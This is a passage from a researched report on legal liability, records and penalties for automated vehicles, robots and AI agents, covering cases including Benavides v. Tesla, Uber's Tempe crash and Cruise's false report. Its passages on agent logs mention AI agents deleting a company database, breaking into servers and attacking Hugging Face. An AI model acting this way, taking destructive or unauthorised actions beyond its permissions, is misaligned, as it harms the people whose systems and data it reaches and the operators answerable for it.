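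The plaintiffs' other main complaint was about marketing. A Tesla film had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. McGee said that Musk's claims hadn't influenced his purchase, and nobody showed that he had seen the film. But he had probably watched videos about the car online, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

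In June 2025 the judge, Beth Bloom, dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented its car, because the two people the car hit had not relied on anything Tesla said. She also dismissed a manufacturing defect claim, because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. She let the claims about the design and the warnings go to a jury. Tesla argued that everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to someone who had heard how Tesla described it.

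Bloom considered the messages on the car's screen closer to instructions than to warnings, because they told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but not that they could be killed if they didn't. The manual did mention injury and death, but McGee had never read it, which would usually have defeated the part of the claim about warnings. Bloom let that part continue because the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made the electronic manual too hard to use.

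In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at 129 million dollars, according to Hoodline (2026). Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own percentage of fault, so Tesla's share of the compensation was 129 × 0.33, or about 42.6 million dollars. The awards to the two plaintiffs, which *Benavides v. Tesla* gives in full, imply this division:

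| Millions of dollars | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Estate of Naibel Benavides Leon | 59.00 | 19.47 |
| Dillon Angulo | 70.00 | 23.10 |
| Total | 129.00 | 42.57 |

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay 200 million dollars in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. This brought the company's total to nearly 243 million. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for 60 million.

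In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Stempel reports in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* that Bloom thought the evidence had "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

### The arguments on appeal

Tesla's best argument is that McGee would have crashed anyway. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he could have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. He had overridden Autopilot's speed limit, and could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. The US Chamber of Commerce adds that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It argues that the jury punished Tesla for not including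 more safety technology than it did, which might lead makers to offer less.

The plaintiffs' best answer is that Tesla knew drivers were misusing Autopilot in this way and could have made it harder at little cost. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that makers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. According to the plaintiffs, Cadillac was preventing drivers from using its Super Cruise system outside those conditions by 2019. By steering for McGee, Autopilot also removed a good reason not to reach for the floor, which is that the driver of an ordinary car who does so soon drifts out of the lane.

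The plaintiffs' strongest complaint seems to be that Tesla let Autopilot work on unsuitable roads, because Tesla's manual already identified the right roads and a competitor had shown that the restriction was possible. The complaint about braking is weaker, because a car that brakes for every object beyond its lane may stop unnecessarily and cause a collision behind it. But the Chamber goes too far in writing that McGee overrode every safety feature. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was still at least partly engaged, but disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

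Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive damages, because Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which strict liability doesn't require. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Tesla followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings, and that the jury put most of the blame on someone else. It cites *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on similar facts in 2025. The evidence in favor of punitive damages includes the 23 lockouts, the safety board's recommendation and the marketing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* also mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash.

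Even if some punitive damages are justified, Florida generally limits them to three times the compensation. Whether the award exceeds that limit depends on which figure the judges multiply. Three times the victims' whole loss is 387 million dollars, so the award would be within the limit. Tesla (2025) argues for multiplying only the compensation it has to pay, which would reduce the punitive damages to about 128 million and its total bill to about 170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want a three-to-one limit if the court doesn't reverse the verdict, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation argues that the Constitution permits no more than a one-to-one ratio, which would make the total about 85 million.

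### What a percentage of fault does to incentives

Dividing the cost by fault can weaken a maker's reason to prevent misuse, even though it seems fair. Suppose the 100-dollar camera in the example would prevent every crash, but the maker expects to pay only 33 per cent of each loss. Fitting the camera would then save the maker 66 dollars per car in claims, so leaving it out and paying the claims would be cheaper. Punitive damages can restore the incentive, though unpredictably. Making the maker pay the whole loss and recover what it can from the driver would restore it more directly.

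Drivers also fare much worse than bystanders under the rule. The Marquette commentary notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who bore 67 per cent of the fault would collect nothing. California instead reduces the award by the driver's share of the fault, however large. In September 2026, IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported that Tesla had settled a Californian case over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The terms are confidential, so the settlement doesn't indicate how a jury would have divided the fault.

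### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and keeps strict liability for defective products. It expressly covers software, including AI systems used over the internet, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

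People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. They can also claim for lost or corrupted data if they didn't use it for professional purposes. PocketOS, the car-rental software company whose database an agent deleted, could not have claimed, because it is a business and used the data professionally.

Under the old rules, a maker could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. The new Directive removes that defence when the defect results from something within the maker's control, including a software update or a failure to supply updates needed for safety. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The robotics firm could therefore be liable if its robots learned on their rounds to ignore low shapes. If the grocery company substantially modified a robot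 outside the firm's control and put it back into service, the company could be liable as if it were the maker.

The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once claimants have presented enough evidence to make their case plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that a product was defective if any of the following is true:

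- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

A further presumption helps the claimant when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They don't make every accident proof of a defect, but they spare an injured person from having to explain how a neural network works.

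In a case like *Benavides*, the largest difference would be who pays. Under the Directive, a maker's liability to the victim stays the same even if a third party also contributed to the harm. If a court found the car defective, the maker would owe a bystander full compensation, though it might recover part of that from the driver. The maker's liability can be reduced if the injured person was also at fault. Claims against the operator still depend mostly on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

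### Google's AI summaries

A Munich court rejected makers' common defence that users knew the system could be wrong. The case was about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The decision, which *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) dates to 28 May 2026, attracted wide attention in June.

The summaries had associated two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the AI had confused them with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. German courts usually hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has told it about an obvious violation. But the Munich judges held Google directly liable because the summaries were its own statements.

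Google argued that users could check the sources and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people could understand the summary by itself, and that being able to disprove a statement doesn't usually excuse whoever made it. They added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone regarded it as unreliable. They also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the linked websites hadn't made the false claims.

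The decision is persuasive because the publishers were not the users. A warning can help a user decide whether to take a risk, but it doesn't protect a publisher whose reputation suffers when the user doesn't check. Benavides Leon and Angulo were in a similar position, since a clearer screen message could have protected them only if McGee had obeyed it.

The ruling has limits. Vetrugno notes that the summary carried no visible warning that it might be unreliable, so the judges were rejecting a defence based on users' general knowledge that such summaries can be wrong. A prominent warning beside a doubtful claim might be treated differently. The court awarded no damages but issued an interim injunction, which PPC Land reports carries fines of up to 250,000 euros per violation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal.

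### Insurance and operators who cannot pay

McGee's 67 per cent share of the loss came to more than 86 million dollars, which almost no driver could pay. Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so the victims bear whatever they can't recover from the driver. Under the EU's rule, the maker of a defective product would bear that shortfall instead.

Operators who can't pay also have less reason to be careful, which Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an operator faces the same 1-in-50,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss but has only $1 million. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $20 instead of $200, and it won't spend $100 on a monitor that would prevent the accident. A large company can create the same problem deliberately by putting its robots in a subsidiary with almost no assets.

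Compulsory insurance deals with both difficulties if the minimum cover is high enough. If an insurer charges 200 dollars more for a machine without a monitor, the operator has a reason to buy a 100-dollar monitor. But if the law requires only 1 million dollars of cover, the insurer will charge about 20 dollars more, and the operator still won't buy one. The insurer also has to check that the monitor is installed and working.

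Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets out a scheme of this kind for self-driving cars. If an insured car on the government's list of such cars causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first, so the victim doesn't have to wait for the insurer and the maker to settle their dispute. The insurer can then claim from the maker or anyone else at fault. It may also be able to recover money from the insured person if they made software changes that the policy prohibited.

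Insurance for AI agents is harder to price because insurers have few past claims to learn from and accidents may not be independent of each other. One bad update could cause every delivery robot of the same model to hit pedestrians on the same morning, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at once. Insurers may respond by excluding AI from ordinary policies, and an operator that doesn't read the exclusion could be uninsured without knowing it.

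Some operators will still have neither insurance nor money. For road accidents, Britain has the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers through a levy on motor insurers. The drawback of a similar fund for robots is that careful operators would pay for careless ones. But a robotics firm can refuse to sell to an uninsured operator and an insurer can charge for the risk, while a pedestrian can do neither.

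## Records that show who did what

A court can divide the cost of a collision only if somebody can show how it happened. The man with the broken wrist knows that a robot hit him, but he may not know whose it was, whether anyone had changed its settings, or whether the employee in the office was looking at the screen. Other people hold nearly all the evidence on these points, and some of it may no longer exist.

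### The chain of evidence

To connect a harm with a person, investigators need several facts, and they usually have to get them from different places.

| What investigators need to know | Where they might find it | What they can't prove without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who was running the system? | Register, customer account | Whom to sue or charge |
| What did that person tell it to do? | Orders, prompts, settings | That someone intended the harm, or that the system departed from its task |
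| What could it reach or change? | Digital keys, permissions | Who gave it the means to do the damage |
| Which mode was it in? | Log of the system switching on and off | Whether a person or the machine was in control |
| What did it sense and do? | Sensor data, commands to motors | That a defect caused the harm |
| Who could have stepped in? | Alerts, staff rotas, supervisors' screens | That a supervisor had a fair chance to prevent it |

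For the delivery robot, the most important record is the history of its settings. If the technician adjusted the robot and nothing recorded the change, the robotics firm can't show that the grocery company altered it. If the robot instead learned by itself to ignore low shapes, the grocery company needs the same history to rule out an alteration.

The records also need a common clock. Suppose the robot sends an alert and the employee presses stop half a second later. If the office computer's clock is two seconds ahead of the robot's, the logs will show a delay of two and a half seconds, and the employee will seem to have reacted slowly.

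### What cars record

Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder, which saves the car's speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. The data stay in the car and, by federal law, belong to its owner or lessee. A later event can overwrite them unless the airbags went off. A December 2024 rule lengthens the required recording from 5 seconds to 20, but still doesn't require the recorder to record whether a driver-assistance system was on.

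A March 2026 NTSB report on two crashes from early 2024 shows the effects of this omission. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stopped vehicles, and three people died. The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module saved no data from the crash, and investigators never found out why. Ford had collected data from the car over the air through two programmes, but one recording ended five and a half minutes before the impact and the other six seconds before. The Philadelphia car's module saved only the last two seconds before the crash. Without Ford's help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on in either car.

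The NTSB asked for better records in 2017, after the fatal Autopilot crash in Williston. NHTSA later planned to consider adding such data to the recorders, but dropped the plan in 2025. In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) asked again, this time for a rule requiring new Level 2 cars to record when the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had.

The European Union already requires recorders in new passenger cars to cover accident-avoidance systems, including automatic steering. The regulation, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, the date and time, and any information about the driver from the recorded data. This protects privacy, but investigators need other evidence to establish who was driving.

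Cars that can drive themselves for a time need a longer record of who was in control. Doherty (2021) describes a United Nations group's work on a second device, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, the device records the time whenever the driving system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. It stays in the car and must have room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks UN vehicle rules, the group designed it mainly to monitor safety, though lawyers may use the data too. The device can show that the car was driving itself, but it records little of what the car's sensors detected.

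### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour in Katy, near Houston. The street ends at a junction where drivers must turn right, but the Tesla went straight on and hit a house at more than 70 miles an hour, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

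NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account released on 15 July, identifies the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), another of Tesla's Level 2 systems. Butler had engaged it, but data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. KPRC AM 950's *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter and that Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

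The pedal data are strong evidence that the software didn't choose that speed, but they don't show why Butler's foot was on the pedal. A driver who faints can press the accelerator, and one who panics can mistake it for the brake. Police found searches on his phone for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which suggest he was impatient with the software but don't show what he was doing that evening. Medical evidence and any cabin-camera recording would be better evidence of that. The Next Web summarised the findings as showing that the driver, not the software, caused the crash, but the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause.

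Tesla had published the main facts three weeks before the NTSB did. On 22 June its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, reached 73 miles an hour and kept pressing after the impact, as Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) recounts. The NTSB's findings matched his account, but until they came out, the public knew only what Tesla, a likely defendant, had chosen to release from its own records.

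### The ethical black box

Most robots have nothing like a car's crash recorder. In 2017 Alan Winfield, a robotics researcher in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), which they wrote with four colleagues, says the box should store camera images, sound and other sensor data, the commands sent to the motors, and the AI's high-level decisions.

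Such a box on the delivery robot could show whether the sensors missed the kneeling man, which would point toward the technician's adjustment. It could also show whether the sensors detected him but the software took him for litter, which would point toward what the robot had learned, or whether the software ordered a stop but the brakes failed, which would point toward the robot's maintenance or construction.

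*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the idea in a staged accident. One volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton, and others interviewed the witnesses and compared their accounts with the log. An exercise like this can test the procedure, but its participants don't risk losing a job or a lawsuit, as people involved in a real accident might.

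The box remains a proposal. Its designers published a draft standard in 2022, but no general law requires robots to carry one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left open what it should record, how often, over what period and how to protect privacy. The paper claims that recording a robot's internal states would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. That is plausible for the robots it discusses, which have a separate component for ethical reasoning. A large neural network's internal state is a huge set of numbers, and an investigator who has all of them may still not know why the network classified a man as litter.

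AI agents that reason in writing leave a record that is easier to read, such as the OpenAI agent's remark that its attack was "arguably unauthorized". A note written during the event is better evidence than the explanation Crane got from his agent afterwards, but it may still omit the real reason for the decision.

### Drone registers and remote identification

A robot's black box is no help if the robot has left the scene and nobody knows who owns it. The British principles of 2011 suggested a register for this reason, and drones now have one. In the United States, owners must register most drones heavier than 250 grams with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and renew every three years. During flight, most registered drones must also broadcast an identification number, their position, height and speed, and the position of the controls or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable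 receiver can pick this up, but only the FAA and authorised officials can match the number to a name.

The rule doesn't require anyone to store the broadcasts. If no receiver was on when a drone hit someone, there may be no record to consult. The register names the drone's owner, who may have lent it to somebody else. A person planning an attack can also disable the broadcast or build a drone without one.

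### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The maker mostly decides which events to log, as long as they help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, and what input produced a match. They must also name the person who verified the result, which few other logging rules require.

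Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties along with other rules for high-risk systems.

A six-month minimum is short, given that the EU's Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was liable. A company that keeps records only for the minimum period could lawfully delete the evidence before the person sues. Rejected job applicants are even worse off, since they may not learn for a year that software screened them out. A retention period tied to the deadline for claims would make more sense, at least for records of decisions about particular people.

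### Identifiers and logs for AI agents

When an agent uses its operator's digital key, the computer receiving it may be able to check only that the key is valid, not whether a person or a program is using it or what the operator asked for. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose identifiers that show a website when it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps who made and operates that agent. They also propose that the companies running agents keep logs of what the agents do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, adds a signed credential stating whom the agent acts for and what it may do. At PocketOS, a credential limited to web addresses could have allowed Railway's system to refuse the deletion, as long as the system checked the credential.

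Neither proposal settles how long anyone should keep the records. Identifiers also have a more basic weakness, because an agent that breaks into a server is unlikely to identify itself. OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic found break-ins by its own agents in its test records. For the worst incidents so far, the most useful evidence was the log held by the company that ran the agents. Victims depend on that company to check its logs and tell them what it finds.

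### Reporting crashes to the regulator

American road-safety law deals with this problem by requiring companies to report. In June 2021 NHTSA served a Standing General Order on 108 companies, with a 24-hour deadline for the most serious crashes, as Inside Global Tech (2021) describes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has applied since 16 June 2025 and is less demanding:

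| System | Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or higher | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Level 3 or higher | A vehicle towed away | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Level 3 or higher | Most other crashes with property damage | The 15th of the following month |

A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company therefore can't avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the software switched off or the driver overrode it just before impact. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports carry penalties of up to 27,874 dollars per violation per day, with a maximum of about 139 million dollars for a related series of violations.

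Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, the written narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Consumer Reports (2026) objects most to keeping the narrative secret, because the narrative can explain how a crash happened. The third item matters at least as much for responsibility, because it helps show whether the driver was using the system where the maker intended.

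The larger weakness is that the duty begins only when a company has notice of a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Consumer Reports wants any maker technically able to monitor its cars to have a duty to find and report crashes. In May 2026, NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that information from any source counts as notice, and kept the definition. That doesn't answer the objection, because a company that avoids collecting crash data will still receive less information.

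From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, while nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, and the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes of other makes. Ranking carmakers by these totals would therefore penalise Tesla for collecting more crash data. The NTSB has proposed requiring every new Level 2 car to notify its maker of a reportable crash.

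### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It failed to detect her underneath, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her more than 20 feet. Cruise knew about the crash within hours.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, sets out what the company told NHTSA. On a video call the morning after the crash, employees described it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise's written report, filed that afternoon, also left out the dragging. The company gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day but never corrected the report, even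 when it filed another one ten days after the crash.

Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* covers the penalties in California, and *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) adds NHTSA's civil fine:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| State of California | Loss of its driverless permit, after which Cruise temporarily stopped all operations |
| California Public Utilities Commission | 112,500 dollars |
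| NHTSA, September 2024 | 1.5 million dollars |
| Federal prosecutors, November 2024 | 500,000 dollars and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The fines total $2,112,500. Under the agreement, Cruise admitted the offence and had to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors could revive the charge if the company broke the terms.

The car had recorded the dragging and NHTSA had the video within a day, but the offence was in the written account. Written accounts matter because a regulator that receives thousands of reports can't watch every video and relies on the descriptions to choose which crashes to investigate.

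### Who is watched and who keeps the file

Good records of a machine often record the people near it too. After a fatal crash in San Antonio, Ford's driver-monitoring camera showed that the driver had looked at the road for a total of one second of the last five, in three short glances. That is valuable evidence, but recording every glance of an office employee on an ordinary day would be oppressive, and managers could use the records to discipline people for looking away from robots that almost never need them. A recorder that continually overwrites itself, and saves data only when something goes wrong, would avoid much of this. It would miss gradual changes in working habits, but companies could track those with totals that don't include names.

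Records can also be wrong about people. In Philadelphia, Ford's system logged the driver as looking toward the windshield for the last five seconds before the crash. When NTSB investigators had someone sit in a similar car and look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the system logged that as looking at the windshield too. The car that crashed had also requested a collision warning just before the impact, but it didn't record whether the driver received it. An investigator who relied on either entry alone could clear a driver who was reading a phone, or blame a driver for ignoring a warning that never came.

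The party under suspicion usually keeps the records and understands them best, so investigators can't simply exclude it. Tesla, for example, is a formal party to the Katy investigation. But investigators can reduce their dependence on the party they are investigating. EU rules require carmakers to protect recorder data from manipulation and make them readable through a standard interface, according to EUR-Lex. A company could also lodge a digital fingerprint of each log with an outsider as soon as the log is written, which would reveal any later change. The fingerprint can't reveal what the company never recorded, so someone outside the company has to decide in advance what goes into the log.

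## Penalties for operators, makers and managers

Suppose the records show that the grocery company was at fault for the broken wrist. Its insurer pays the injured man and the company pays a higher premium the next year, but the manager who gave each supervisor too many robots may hardly notice.

A penalty can deter where compensation doesn't, because many victims never find out who harmed them. Suppose a shortcut saves a company 50,000 dollars and does 100,000 dollars of harm, but only one such case in four is discovered. The company expects to pay 25,000 dollars in compensation, so the shortcut is profitable. If it must also pay a fine of 300,000 dollars in each discovered case, its expected cost rises to a quarter of 400,000 dollars, or 100,000 dollars, which equals the harm. The economist Gary Becker set out this approach to punishment in 1968. Punitive damages can serve the same purpose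 in American civil cases.

A court that convicts someone also declares that the conduct was wrong, even if it was profitable, whereas a company can treat compensation as a cost of doing business. Dismissals and suspensions remove a dangerous operator from the activity whether or not anyone is to blame. For example, a supervisor who can't stay alert should stop supervising robots but doesn't deserve a criminal record.

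### The ladder of penalties

Authorities generally have to prove more about a person's state of mind as the penalty becomes more severe.

| Step | Who imposes it | State of mind usually required |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or retraining | Employer or regulator | None |
| Fine | Regulator | Often none, sometimes negligence |
| Dismissal, or loss of a licence or permit | Employer or licensing authority | Often none, if the person or company broke a rule or endangers the public |
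| Prosecution for a serious offence | Prosecutor and court | Gross negligence, recklessness, knowledge or intent |

Recklessness means consciously ignoring a risk. In most American criminal codes, people are criminally negligent if they fail to notice a serious risk and fall far below the care a reasonable person would take. Some crimes require more than recklessness or negligence. The federal hacking law, for example, requires intentional access. Speeding and other minor offences usually require no particular state of mind.

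Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate to harsher measures only when it fails. This works if the harsher measures are a credible threat. Matching the response to the fault also helps, since retraining reduces errors more than it reduces violations.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over if the system failed. Vasquez was looking down, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

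NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that Vasquez's phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip and that she spent nearly a third of it looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

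Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment requires recklessness, a more blameworthy state of mind than negligence, but the prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore did not settle how far Vasquez, rather than Uber, was to blame for Herzberg's death.

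No court considered Uber's share of the responsibility either. A prosecutor from a neighbouring county reviewed the evidence because the local office had once worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability". Jones Day (2019) notes that she gave no further explanation. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme.

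### What investigators found at Uber

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and never to brake hard merely to soften a crash. Because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other, Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, which left emergency braking to Vasquez.

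About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and make notes on a tablet. The test division had no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also did that job, without experience in safety management.

Uber banned its operators from using phones at the wheel, on penalty of dismissal, but it rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing them. From April 2017 to February 2018 it caught 18 operators using phones, fired nine and retrained the other nine. Vasquez had completed the test route 73 times with the system driving. She had no reprimands and had received a reward for good performance. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had checked her videos before the crash.

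The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. The NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions at Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). The NTSB doesn't assign blame, so these aren't findings of guilt, and American law keeps the agency's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

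A prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". She could have done much of it by putting her phone away, so some punishment was fair. But Uber had given one person a task that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed a lapse, and rarely checked that the task was being done. Uber deserved more scrutiny than it received in a letter that gave no reasons.

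### The Autopilot crash in Gardena

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, is believed to be the first person in the United States to face felony charges over a crash in which the driver was using partial automation. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years.

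| | Rafaela Vasquez | Kevin Aziz Riad |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Uber employee supervising a test car | Driver of a Tesla Model S |
| Charge | Negligent homicide | Two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence |
| Plea | Guilty to endangerment | No contest to both counts |
| Sentence (2023) | Three years' supervised probation | Two years' probation, and restitution of just over 23,000 dollars |
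| Company | No charges; settled with the family | No charges; families sued |

Riad's sentence also included 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) reports that the restitution was announced the same day as Tesla's recall of two million cars. A lawyer for Alcazar Lopez's family said that limiting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would probably have prevented the crash.

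In *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, Bo treats the Tempe crash as typical of a tendency to hold users responsible rather than programmers. Bo would ask whether a programmer could understand and foresee the risk, and whether dealing with it was part of the programmer's job. Uber's programmers probably could have foreseen the risk, because the company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and people sometimes crossed in the middle of the block. It is harder to show that dealing with it was any one programmer's job. A prosecutor can show a jury one driver's phone records, but Uber's failures came from several teams, each of which could say that another safeguard should have worked.

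### Fines under the EU AI Act

Regulators can fine a company without identifying a guilty individual. Article 99 of the AI Act covers both operators and makers, and the guide on agentliability-eu.pages.dev sets out its three levels of fine. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, normally whichever is higher.

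| Breach | Maximum fine | When fines can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other duties, including those of deployers | €15 million or 3% | When each duty starts: December 2027 or August 2028 for most high-risk duties |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | 2 August 2025 |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 |

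For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, 3 per cent is 300 million. Small firms face the lower of 3 per cent of turnover and 15 million euros. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes tailored caps for a new category of firms with fewer than 750 employees and a limited turnover or balance sheet. For such a firm with a turnover of 100 million euros, the lower figure would be 3 million instead of 15 million.

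The European Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently (*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ai-act-law.eu). Article 99 lists intent and negligence only among the factors that affect the amount of a fine. But in 2023 the EU's highest court read a similar list in data-protection law as requiring at least negligence, and it may read Article 99 the same way.

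The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine these providers only in August 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Its expected investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would be an early test of that power, so nobody can yet measure how well the fines deter violations.

### California and the name "Autopilot"

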